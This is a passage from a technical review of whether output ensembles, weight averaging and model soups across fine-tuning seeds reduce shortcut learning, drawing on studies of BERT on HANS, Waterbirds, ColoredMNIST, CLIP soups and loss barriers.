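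The images show black digits on small natural photographs. Each digit has its own set of N background photos, which never appear behind other digits during training. A network can learn either to read the digit or to memorize which photo goes with which label. A larger N means more photos to memorize. In the main test, the photos are the same but the sets are reassigned among the digits, so the backgrounds mislead a network that relies on them. The *background-follow rate* is the share of test images for which the network predicts the digit that the background went with in training.

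Hidayat trained small convolutional networks with about 62,000 parameters from scratch, using squared error as the loss, and averaged the outputs of up to eight. Results were best with eight networks. Accuracy rose from 71.3% for one network to 88.4% for eight, a gain of 17.1 points (95% interval 8.4 to 26.8), and the background-follow rate fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Averaging just two networks produced most of the improvement.

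(The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to more than 100%. That is possible only if some of the reassigned backgrounds still match their digit, in which case a right answer also counts as following the background. A perfect digit reader would then have a follow rate above zero too.)

The lower rate applies to the ensemble's answers, not to those of its individual members. The members are trained separately, and averaging their answers cannot change what they learned. As Hidayat points out, the background-driven mistakes of different networks may just cancel out.

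The gains depended heavily on N. With very few backgrounds per digit, both single networks and ensembles followed the backgrounds almost 100% of the time. At N = 4, ensembling raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, a single network already scored above 91%, which left little room for improvement. Ensembling helped most at intermediate values of N, where the networks had only partly learned the shortcut and differed in how they used it.

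A second test used photographs that none of the networks had seen in training. At N = 4, ensembling eight networks raised accuracy on these from 45.7% to 67.6%, a gain of about 22 points. The gain was less than five points when the same networks faced familiar backgrounds in misleading places. Lin and colleagues' theory suggests this is because a familiar background pushes all the networks towards the same wrong digit, while an unfamiliar one may push each network towards a different digit. Hidayat warns against comparing the two tests too directly, since new photographs also change the images in other ways.

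The gain from ensembling also depends on the loss. With the more common logarithmic loss (cross-entropy), the largest gain was 5.3 points, at N = 16. At N = 8, the reported differences between the two losses imply that a single network trained with cross-entropy scored about 38% and an ensemble of eight about 37%. The ensemble was no better than one of its members, as expected when most runs follow the same proxy. The 17-point gain was obtained with a less common loss and a favourable number of backgrounds.

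### Ensembles and larger single models

A developer could spend the extra computation that an ensemble needs on one larger model instead, so the fair comparison is between those two.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles of image classifiers have *effective robustness*. When single models' accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on the ordinary one, the points often lie close to a line. A method has effective robustness if it does better on the shifted set than this line predicts, rather than only moving further along the line.

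Abe and colleagues fitted the lines to 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They formed ensembles of four networks that differed only in their seeds. The shifted test sets included newly collected photos of the same classes and artificially distorted images. The ensembles were more accurate than their members but fell on the same lines as the single models. The fitted coefficients for ensembles and single models differed by at most 1%. The same was true for squared-error and logarithmic scores, and for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

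Larger single models improved on much the same images as ensembles did. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same Brier score as one wider network, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newer test set collected in the same way. Abe and colleagues compared the improvement from ensembling with the improvement from using the wider network for each image, and found a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. They still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve a model, since training one large model to the same standard can be difficult. But they found no gain in robustness from ensembles that a suitable single model could not also provide.

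This agrees with the gains that Ovadia and colleagues measured on distorted images, but gives ensembling less credit for them. The earlier comparison with a network that had twice as many filters suggested that size alone was not enough. But when Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that performed equally well, the ensemble's special advantage disappeared.

Their result is harder to apply to shortcuts that reverse. The lines exist because accuracy on ordinary and shifted images depends on similar abilities. For the BERT models, MNLI accuracy hardly predicted HANS accuracy, so there is no useful line to compare an ensemble with. An ensemble can evidently gain a lot on a shortcut test without a matching gain on ordinary inputs. In Hidayat's experiment, ensembling at N = 8 raised accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds by 17 points, while accuracy on ordinary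 test images was high throughout.

But Hidayat also found a larger network that beat a small ensemble. At N = 16, a network with 369,000 parameters scored 25.4 points higher than an ensemble of two shallower networks with 349,000 parameters in total. The interval for that difference is wide, from 7.4 to 42.5 points. Hidayat excluded runs of both designs that had failed to learn the original task.

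Size also doesn't reliably protect against a shortcut. At N = 8, the same large network scored only 26.6% on its own and the shallower one 13.0%, while the network with 62,000 parameters scored 71.3%. Memorizing the backgrounds may be easier for a bigger network, although the three designs also differ in other ways, and Hidayat used one training recipe for all of them. Extra capacity can help a model learn either the intended rule or a more elaborate proxy, depending on which the training data make easier to learn.

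### Accuracy on the worst group

In most real datasets, a shortcut fails on only a minority of examples, so a model that follows it can still have high average accuracy. Researchers therefore divide the test examples into groups and report the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds cut from photos and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. In the usual version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

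*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training reaches 90.7% average accuracy on this version but 64.9% on the worst group. When the background matches in every training image, the figures drop to 74.8% and 46.4%. An ensemble that raised the average by a point or two might have left worst-group accuracy unchanged.

Studies of seed ensembles disagree about which groups benefit most. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that ensembling networks of the same design helps the worst-performing groups a great deal and the best-performing ones only slightly. It recommends adding networks even after average performance has stopped improving. In most of its experiments, though, the groups were classes, such as those with the lowest accuracy, so the benefit may not extend to groups in which a shortcut points to the wrong answer.

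Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, defined groups by age, gender and race instead. They trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays, and compared ensembles of ten with their average members on 15 combinations of task and group. The ensembles always performed better overall, but the gain was often larger for the group that was already better off.

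In the clearest case, the networks judged from a photo whether a person was at least 40. Ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but it also widened the gaps between men and women. The gap in how often the classifier gave the positive answer grew by 2.2 points, and the gap in how often it recognized true positives grew by 1.7 points. Most of the increase came from adding the second network. In some other tasks, the gaps narrowed slightly.

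Schweighofer and colleagues favour the explanation that ensemble members disagree more on some groups than on others. Averaging can correct more where members disagree, so those groups gain more. If a shortcut leads all the networks to make the same mistakes on one group, that group gains least. Adjusting the decision thresholds after training removed much of the unfairness while keeping the ensemble's better performance, but this requires knowing each person's group.

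The gap between groups can widen even when both gain accuracy, if the better-off group gains more. These measurements therefore don't show how far an ensemble would raise the 64.9% on Waterbirds. Hidayat's thesis doesn't answer this either, and lists Waterbirds among the standard datasets on which its results still need testing.

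## When can the weights of separate runs be averaged?

Averaging the runs' weights takes less compute than ensembling their outputs, but the resulting network may not work at all. Whether it works depends largely on how similar the runs already are, which limits the rules a weight average can combine.

### How two good networks can average to a bad one

Networks A and B each have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each network adds up the outputs of its two units. In A the weights are 1 and −1, so one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, and the network outputs |x|, the absolute value of x. B has the same units in the opposite order, with weights −1 and 1, so it also outputs |x|. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. An output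 ensemble of A and B still outputs |x|.

Large networks have the same problem with many more units. If two networks start from different random weights, we have no reason to expect a given unit to have the same role in both. In fine-tuning runs, the units already have roles when training starts and usually keep them.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same ImageNet model with classifiers trained from random weights. They tested networks at points along the straight line between the weights of two runs. Performance did not drop between two fine-tuned runs, but it clearly dropped between two runs trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned runs also made more similar mistakes, and their weights were much closer together. On one set of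 photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for runs trained from random weights.

A shared starting point is therefore not enough. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), runs typically connect along a straight line only if they share the early part of training or have their units rearranged to match. Pretraining provides that shared early part.

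### Measuring the barrier

Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ, and let θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₁ + α · θ₂ be a point on the line between two runs. The *loss barrier* is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α) · L(θ₁) + α · L(θ₂)] }, with α between 0 and 1

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one run to the other, so the barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds it. Two runs are *linearly connected* if their barrier is close to zero.

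Suppose the two runs have losses of 0.40 and 0.50, and averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of 0.80. If the loss changed linearly from one run to the other, it would be 0.45 at the midpoint, so the averaged model's loss is 0.35 higher. For this pair and one other, the table shows the loss at five points on the line between the two runs' weights.

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 | Barrier | Convexity gap |
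|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Pair B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

Pair B has no barrier, because the loss never exceeds 0.50. But it has a bump in the middle, where the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and falls again. The *convexity gap* is the largest barrier on any part of the line, so this bump gives Pair B a positive gap.

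A low barrier does not guarantee a good average. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports small barriers between some networks whose interpolated versions were up to 15% less accurate. The networks had trained on different subsets of the data, a harder case than changing the seed. Averaging three or more runs can also produce a high loss, even if every pair of runs is connected.

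### Two groups among the BERT runs

Neyshabur and colleagues studied only images. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. They found that starting from the same pretrained weights does not always prevent barriers.

They first selected the five best and five worst runs on the HANS category that varied most across runs, sentence pairs whose words match but whose answer is "not entailment". For each pair of runs, they moved between the two sets of weights in steps of a tenth and measured the loss on 512 examples. The best runs connected well to one another, and so did the worst. Between a good run and a bad one, MNLI loss rose in the middle and accuracy fell.

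Juneja and colleagues then computed the convexity gap between every pair of runs and used a clustering algorithm to sort the runs into two groups. The algorithm used only MNLI loss, but the groups differed sharply on HANS.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 88 | 12 |
| Mean MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean HANS accuracy, words match, answer is "not entailment" | 30.1% | 9.6% |
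| Standard deviation of that HANS accuracy | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Runs in the smaller group treat a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. Runs in the larger group are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to use another shortcut, accepting any hypothesis that forms a complete grammatical unit within the premise. For example, "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" contains the unit "the doctor slept" but does not imply it. The smaller group tends to do better on such pairs, probably because its runs have not learned to recognize these units.

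So the barrier separates runs that favour one shortcut from runs that favour another, and neither group follows the intended rule.

By the table's figures, the difference between the two group means accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy across seeds. The other 70% is variation among runs in the same group, so runs can be linearly connected and still differ a lot in how heavily they rely on a shortcut.

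*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examined where the same BERT models differ internally by joining the early layers of one run to the later layers of another and measuring accuracy on MNLI. Joining a run that did well on HANS to one that did badly barely reduced accuracy at early layers, but reduced it significantly when the join came more than three quarters of the way through the network. Runs of the same type could be joined at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. The two types of run therefore seem to share most of their processing and diverge near the end.

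### Paraphrases and grammaticality

Juneja and colleagues again found two groups when they fine-tuned 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for judging whether two questions are duplicates. They tested these runs on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with the words rearranged, often changing the meaning. The larger group did only slightly better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.436 against 0.424.

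On this task, the ordinary test scores separate the groups more clearly than the PAWS-QQP scores do. The groups may differ in general quality, or in some strategy that PAWS-QQP does not capture. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this and say that how the models handle rearranged words may not be the right way to describe the difference.

As fine-tuning continued, paraphrase runs near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in. Training for longer would therefore often fail to move a shortcut-following run to the other group.

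On a third task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 runs was an outlier. All the substantial convexity gaps involved this run, which also did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources. One run can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a run that connects badly to the others can be the best one to keep.

### Lower loss between two bad runs

When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two of the worst BERT runs, the loss on HANS fell well below that of either run, but accuracy did not rise consistently.

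Averaging outputs can have the same effect, as in the earlier calculation with 30% correct runs. Juneja and colleagues infer that the interpolated models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Which averages pass a validation check

Developers normally check an averaged model on held-out data that resemble the training data. If a barrier separates the runs, the average is likely to lose accuracy on those data, and developers will discard it or leave out the run that caused the drop. The averages they keep will therefore tend to combine runs that already share a strategy.

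This is an inference, because Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of runs and did not test which averages of more than two runs would pass a validation check. They suggest that loss barriers between runs may explain why weight averaging has worked less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

If 88% of new seeds led to the larger BERT group, five random seeds would all do so about 53% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one of the five runs would come from the smaller group. The average would then lie only a fifth of the way from the mean of the other four runs to the outlier. That may be too close to the four for accuracy to fall much, so the average might pass the check. In either case, the averaged model would probably resemble the larger group.

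This check helps a developer get a model that follows the intended rule only if most runs already follow it. Otherwise, the check favours an average of runs that rely on the same proxy. In the grammaticality task, it could have excluded the run that generalized best.

### Connected runs can follow different rules

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjecture in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two runs with a barrier between them must rely on different features, unless the barrier arises only because their units are in a different order. They do not conjecture the converse, that runs with different rules always have a barrier between them, which would strengthen the inference above. To test what a model relies on, they change one feature of the input at a time, such as the background, and check whether the loss rises. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are insensitive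 to the same changes.

They proved their conjecture for a simple network with one hidden layer and tested it on larger image classifiers. But they note that runs relying on different features can be linearly connected if the features are about equally complex. A lack of barriers therefore does not prove that runs share a rule.

In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, placed so that its position revealed the correct label. A network trained on photos with and without boxes learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photos without boxes. With a small learning rate (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box.

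They also designed a method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, that deliberately creates a barrier. It trains the network on photos without boxes while raising the loss at points between the new weights and the old ones. Another loss term encourages the network to process photos the same way with or without boxes. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three seeds, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the photos.

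| Test photos | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct label | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Photo replaced at random, box unchanged (lower is better) | 90.1% | 8.8% |

The two methods looked almost the same on photos without boxes. But when the photo no longer matched the box, the ordinary fine-tuned networks still gave the label the box indicated 90.1% of the time.

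If several fine-tuning runs all stay connected to a pretrained model that relies on a shortcut, and all keep the shortcut, their average will probably keep it too, though Lubana and colleagues did not average separate runs. Removing the shortcut may require a run that is separated from the pretrained model by a barrier, and such a run averages badly with the others. Lubana and colleagues' method also requires data without the shortcut, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

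### Does longer pretraining remove the barriers?

RoBERTa is a language model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues analysed RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, the runs did much better on HANS and, unlike the BERT runs, formed no clear groups. The barriers between them were still about as large as those between BERT runs, so barriers can occur without dividing runs neatly by strategy.

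A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning runs linearly connected. The proposed reason is that heavy pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every run uses that set. The post counts RoBERTa as an example, although the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found do not support this. It predicts that the largest language models will behave more like BERT, because developers typically pretrain them on each text only once. The post was written in about two hours and offers no new experiments.

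More recent measurements suggest that runs often do connect. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests on 18 models, each trained with different seeds to show a behaviour. The behaviour persisted along the straight line between the weights of two such versions, but not when the researchers moved the same distance in a random direction. This shows that averaging can preserve a behaviour that training targeted, but not whether it preserves rules that only unfamiliar inputs reveal.

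*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods on a text encoder trained to make decisions, examines the midpoint between the weights of two runs with different seeds. One pair of runs had a small barrier of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy (interval 0.1 to 1.5), and another pair had no clear barrier. The two runs in the first pair disagreed on 8.3% of decisions, and their midpoint disagreed with one of them on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%. These figures imply that the midpoint almost always agreed with at least one of the runs, and that it agreed with each about equally often where they differed.

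### Rearranging the units

In the example with |x|, swapping the two units of network B would make it identical to network A, and the average would then work. Such a rearrangement, called a *permutation*, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable permutation would remove most of the barrier between any two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task. Ainsworth and colleagues later found such permutations for some image classifiers, but only after making the networks much wider than usual.

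This does not seem to explain the barriers between the BERT runs. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each attention head (a part of the network that relates words to one another) and found that the units already matched best in their original order. Their method may have missed a better permutation, but units that start from the same pretrained weights should stay in the same order.

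Permutation also has limits for language models trained from different random weights. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that fully re-initialized transformers became linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large collections of text, the barriers remained even after an extensive search for ways to reorder the attention heads. For now, averaging is much more dependable when the runs start from the same pretrained model.

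### Very wide networks

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that width alone can make averaging work. They trained pairs of image classifiers, 16 or 32 times wider than usual, from different random weights, then averaged each pair's weights without rearranging the neurons. The averaged networks were only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

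A wider version of the |x| example shows why. Suppose each network has four hidden units. Network A computes |x| with units 1 and 2, network B computes it with units 3 and 4, and all the weights on each network's unused units are zero. Averaging halves the weights into and out of every unit, so each pair of units now produces |x|/4, and the averaged network outputs |x|/2 instead of |x|.

Real networks overlap more than this, but Ito and colleagues found that wide networks tend to use only a small share of their units and that the overlap between two networks shrinks with width. The averaged network then behaves much like an output ensemble of the originals. Each layer weakens the signal, so the averaged network's predictions are too uncertain, and the loss barrier disappears only after rescaling the outputs. Averaging also required a fairly strong penalty on large weights during training.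 With a weaker penalty, large barriers returned.

In such networks, a validation check might no longer exclude runs that follow different rules, because the average could contain both rules. The outcome would then depend on how many runs follow each rule and how confident their predictions are, as it does for output ensembles. Ito and colleagues did not test this, and they studied only small image datasets.

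### Similar runs repeat one another's errors

Fine-tuned runs average well because they are similar, but similar runs have fewer mistakes that averaging can cancel. Hepburn and colleagues measured the *wrong agreement*, which is how often two members of an ensemble give the same wrong answer, for output ensembles of networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10. They compared ensembles whose members came from the straight line between two connected networks with ensembles of networks that were trained from different random weights and had barriers between them.

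| Network type | Wrong agreement, connected | Wrong agreement, separate | Ensemble accuracy, connected | Ensemble accuracy, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11 | 0.196 | 0.112 | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| One hidden layer | 0.245 | 0.185 | 52.4% | 53.8% |

In the two deeper designs, connected members shared wrong answers almost twice as often, and their ensembles were five or six percentage points less accurate. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference one would see between fine-tuning seeds, because points on a line between two networks are bound to resemble each other more than separately trained runs do, even connected ones.

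Developers can make fine-tuning runs easier to average by training the new classifier layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, so that the runs begin full fine-tuning with nearly the same classifier. When Juneja and colleagues applied this method to BERT on MNLI, the convexity gaps shrank dramatically and the strong grouping disappeared, but results on HANS shifted only slightly. They point out that the resulting models are also more alike, so ensembling them helps less.

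## What do model soups gain across fine-tuning seeds?

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model usually have no loss barrier between them, so averaging their weights into a model soup often works. Most experiments with soups vary the learning rate and other settings along with the seed, and report average accuracy. Only a few vary the seed alone or test which rule the model follows.

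### Uniform and greedy soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times, keep the run with the best validation score and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the runs instead. A *uniform soup* is the mean of all the runs' weights. A *greedy soup* includes only runs that help:

1. Measure each run's accuracy on held-out validation data and sort the runs from best to worst.
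2. Start the soup with the best run.
3. Average the next run with those already in the soup and measure the validation accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new run if accuracy has not fallen, and drop it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining runs.

A greedy soup can never score below the best single run on the validation data, but a uniform soup can. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, show that building a uniform soup amounts to taking a gradient step towards each run's weights in turn. This uses no data, so it can't separate good runs from bad ones.

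For their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, randomly varying the learning rate, the length of training and several other settings. They set aside about 2% of the training images for validation and tested the resulting models on ImageNet and five variants of it, including one made up of sketches.

| | ImageNet | Mean of five variants |
|---|---|---|
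| Best run on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best run on ImageNet | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup of all runs | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 runs) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Output ensemble of all runs | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup beat the best run by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the variants. With ViT-G, a much larger image model, the greedy soup used 14 of 58 runs. It scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on the variants, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the run that did best in validation. Gains on text were smaller. BERT soups gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and nothing on two others.

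These average accuracies show that soups cope better with unfamiliar images. They do not show whether the soups rely less on any particular proxy.

### What validation data can select for

The greedy recipe chooses runs by their accuracy on in-distribution data, where a proxy may score as well as the intended rule. At the rate found in MNLI's training data, for example, a validation set of 10,000 pairs would contain only about seven that contradict the word-matching proxy. A run that got all seven right would score 0.07 percentage points higher than one that got them all wrong. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs differed by up to 1.2 points on MNLI, so other differences between runs would easily hide that advantage.

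Selection also had a drawback in the CLIP experiment. The uniform soup, which involved no selection, did worse than the greedy soup on ImageNet but better on the variants. When Wortsman and colleagues added runs to the greedy soup in random order, accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet, to 80.79%, and rose on the variants, to 51.30%.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) gives individual results for 70 of these CLIP runs. Their accuracy on the variants ranged from 36.7% to 50.7%, and the best run nearly matched the greedy soup there. But that run scored only 78.1% on ImageNet, so a developer choosing by validation accuracy would have discarded it.

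Much of the greedy soup's 2.9-point gain on the variants therefore arises because the run it is compared with wasn't chosen for its accuracy on them. A developer with labelled examples from the variants could have picked a single run that did about as well on them as the soup. But the soup needed no such examples, and it was almost three points more accurate on ImageNet than that run.

### Why soups resemble output ensembles

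Let θ̄ be the average of M runs' weights. If run m is close to θ̄, its output is approximately

f(x; θₘ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + slope · (θₘ − θ̄)

where the slope describes how the output changes with the weights. When we average this over all the runs, the differences θₘ − θ̄ cancel, because θ̄ is their mean. The runs' average output is therefore approximately the output of the averaged model. The approximation gets worse as the runs move apart, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the distance.

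Ramé and colleagues add a *locality term* of order Δ² to the error formula for output ensembles, where Δ is the largest distance between any run's weights and the average. In the earlier |x| example, the approximation failed because the two networks' weights were too far apart, even though their outputs were identical.

The covariance and locality terms trade off against each other. Runs that make different errors have a lower covariance, but their weights may be too far apart to average. In Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), Ramé and colleagues average separate runs that have the same starting weights and moderately different settings. When they varied the settings too widely or gave the classifiers different starting weights, the average sometimes did worse than the individual runs.

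Wortsman and colleagues derived a more specific comparison for two runs. For an equal average, and after rescaling the outputs so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy,

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ (V − C)/8

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the runs, and is positive when the loss is bowl-shaped. V measures how unevenly the two runs' scores differ across the labels that are likely under the soup's predictions. V is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the runs give similar outputs or the soup is very confident.

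Two runs with different rules may give very different scores on inputs where those rules disagree. V can then be large, and the soup may do worse than the ensemble even without a loss barrier. Wortsman and colleagues did not test runs with known rules. When they compared soups and ensembles of random pairs of CLIP runs, ensembles often did slightly better on ImageNet and soups slightly better on the variants.

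### Averaging along one run

A developer can also average weights saved at different points in a single run. *Stochastic weight averaging* continues training with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, and averages weights sampled at regular intervals. *SWAD* (2021) adapted this method to unfamiliar image domains, aiming for *flat minima*, regions where the loss changes little when the weights change. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) combines the outputs of several models, each averaged along its own run.

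Ramé and colleagues doubt that flatness fully explains the success of weight averaging, because a method that directly seeks flat minima does worse on unfamiliar domains. They compared averaging weights from separate runs with averaging weights along one run on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as clip art and photographs of the same kinds of object. The model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out.

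For each of three random splits of the data, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network 20 times with different settings. They chose the single run and the moving average by validation accuracy. The table gives mean accuracy over the five datasets, with a randomly initialized classifier and with one trained alone before the main fine-tuning.

| Method | Random classifier | Classifier trained first |
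|---|---|---|
| Single run | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Moving average along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Greedy soup of up to 20 runs | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Uniform soup of 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Uniform soup of 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging weights along a single run. With a randomly initialized classifier, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points, and a uniform soup of 20 separate runs added only another 0.2. When the classifier was trained first, the soup added 0.5 points. SWAD's published accuracy with a randomly initialized classifier is 66.9%, which is also close to that of a soup of many runs.

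Averaging usually reduced the spread as well. Ramé and colleagues report a mean and a ± figure over the three data splits, which the main text calls a standard deviation and the appendix calls a standard error. The ± figures reflect changes in the data and the selected settings as well as seed variation. In the two test domains below, both with the classifier trained first, averaging affected the mean differently.

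| Method | Artworks | Wildlife photos, location 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 63.9 ± 1.2% | 59.9 ± 4.2% |
| Moving average along one run | 67.4 ± 0.4% | 54.6 ± 1.4% |
| Uniform soup of 20 runs | 68.4 ± 0.2% | 56.3 ± 1.9% |

On artworks, the more typical domain, adding runs to the soup raised mean accuracy and reduced the standard deviation, with ten runs giving much of the benefit. On wildlife photos, averaging also made the results more consistent, but mean accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points. Anyone looking only at the spread would have counted this as an improvement, though three splits are too few to be sure that the fall in accuracy is real.

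*Ensemble of Averages* describes a related instability within a single run. Accuracy on an unfamiliar domain can rise and fall during training, which makes it hard to choose a stopping point from in-distribution validation data. Averaging weights along the run makes accuracy steadier, and ensembles of averaged models are steadier than ordinary ensembles. This helps a developer decide when to stop, but it doesn't address whether two seeds lead to the same rule.

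### When the colour reverses

The DomainBed results are average accuracies on images that differ from the training images mainly in appearance. Ramé and colleagues also tested averaging on ColoredMNIST, where colour is a shortcut that reverses between training and testing. A handwritten digit's colour usually indicates its label during training, but indicates the wrong label 90% of the time in the test environment.

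Ordinary training scored about 10% in that environment, as a model that used only colour would. Ramé and colleagues report that uniform soups and moving averages did worse than ordinary training. The greedy soup did no harm, because it selected only a few runs. They conclude that averaging cannot remove a bias the runs share.

This is the most direct evidence from these experiments about which rule an averaged model follows, and it is unfavourable. A shared bias explains why averaging did not help, but not why it made results worse. The uniform soup may have done worse because it included weak runs, while the ordinary baseline used only the run with the best validation accuracy. The weights may also have been harder to average because the networks were small convolutional networks rather than the pretrained network used for the other datasets.

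### Changing only the seed

Wortsman and colleagues also combined 20 models that differed only in their seeds to test *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An output ensemble improved calibration, but a soup did not have the same effect. When the individual models give conflicting answers, a soup may therefore be as confident as a single run, and a developer can no longer see the disagreement.

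Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, tested more directly whether models fine-tuned with different seeds can be averaged. They pretrained ten vision transformers on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They made soups of models that differed in only one respect, such as the seed, the learning rate or the optimizer.

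Averaging over fine-tuning seeds was the most promising of these options, but it did not always improve on the best individual model. Averaging over the other settings nearly always reduced accuracy. Averaging the last five epochs of a single run usually gave small gains.

Averaging weights across the ten pretrained models failed. Falk and colleagues first used an existing method, Git Re-Basin, to rearrange the models' units so that they matched, but none of the averaged models scored above 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes. The method may not suit transformers, or combining so many models at once may be too hard. If the pretrained model determines which rule most of its fine-tuning runs learn, as Yang and Park's results suggest, developers would want to combine runs from different pretrained models. This experiment suggests they should combine the outputs instead of the weights.

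Falk and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, so their results show which models can be averaged without losing accuracy, but not what rule the averaged models follow.

### Ten seeds of ALBERT

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, looked at individual mistakes as well as accuracy. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with ten seeds to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, then repeated this with stochastic weight averaging. They averaged weights within each run, starting after two epochs, so ten seeds still produced ten models.

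They tested these models with CheckList, a method for building simple tests of particular language abilities. One test negates a positive sentence, and another checks whether the model can match emotions to the film genres they suit. They also measured how much the models' mistakes overlapped, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table leaves out one seed that performed unusually badly, which they also excluded from their main analysis. The mean accuracies are calculated from their figures for each seed.

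| Nine seeds | Ordinary fine-tuning | Averaged along each run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on reviews | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 94.2%, 95.1% | 93.9%, 95.4% |
| Agreement on mistakes, reviews | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on mistakes, negated positive sentences | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Agreement on mistakes, film genres | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Averaging slightly raised mean accuracy, but the gap between the seeds' lowest and highest scores grew from 0.9 to 1.5 points. That increase is about five of the validation set's 872 sentences, so it may be chance. Averaging also did not help the omitted outlier seed, whose accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.9%.

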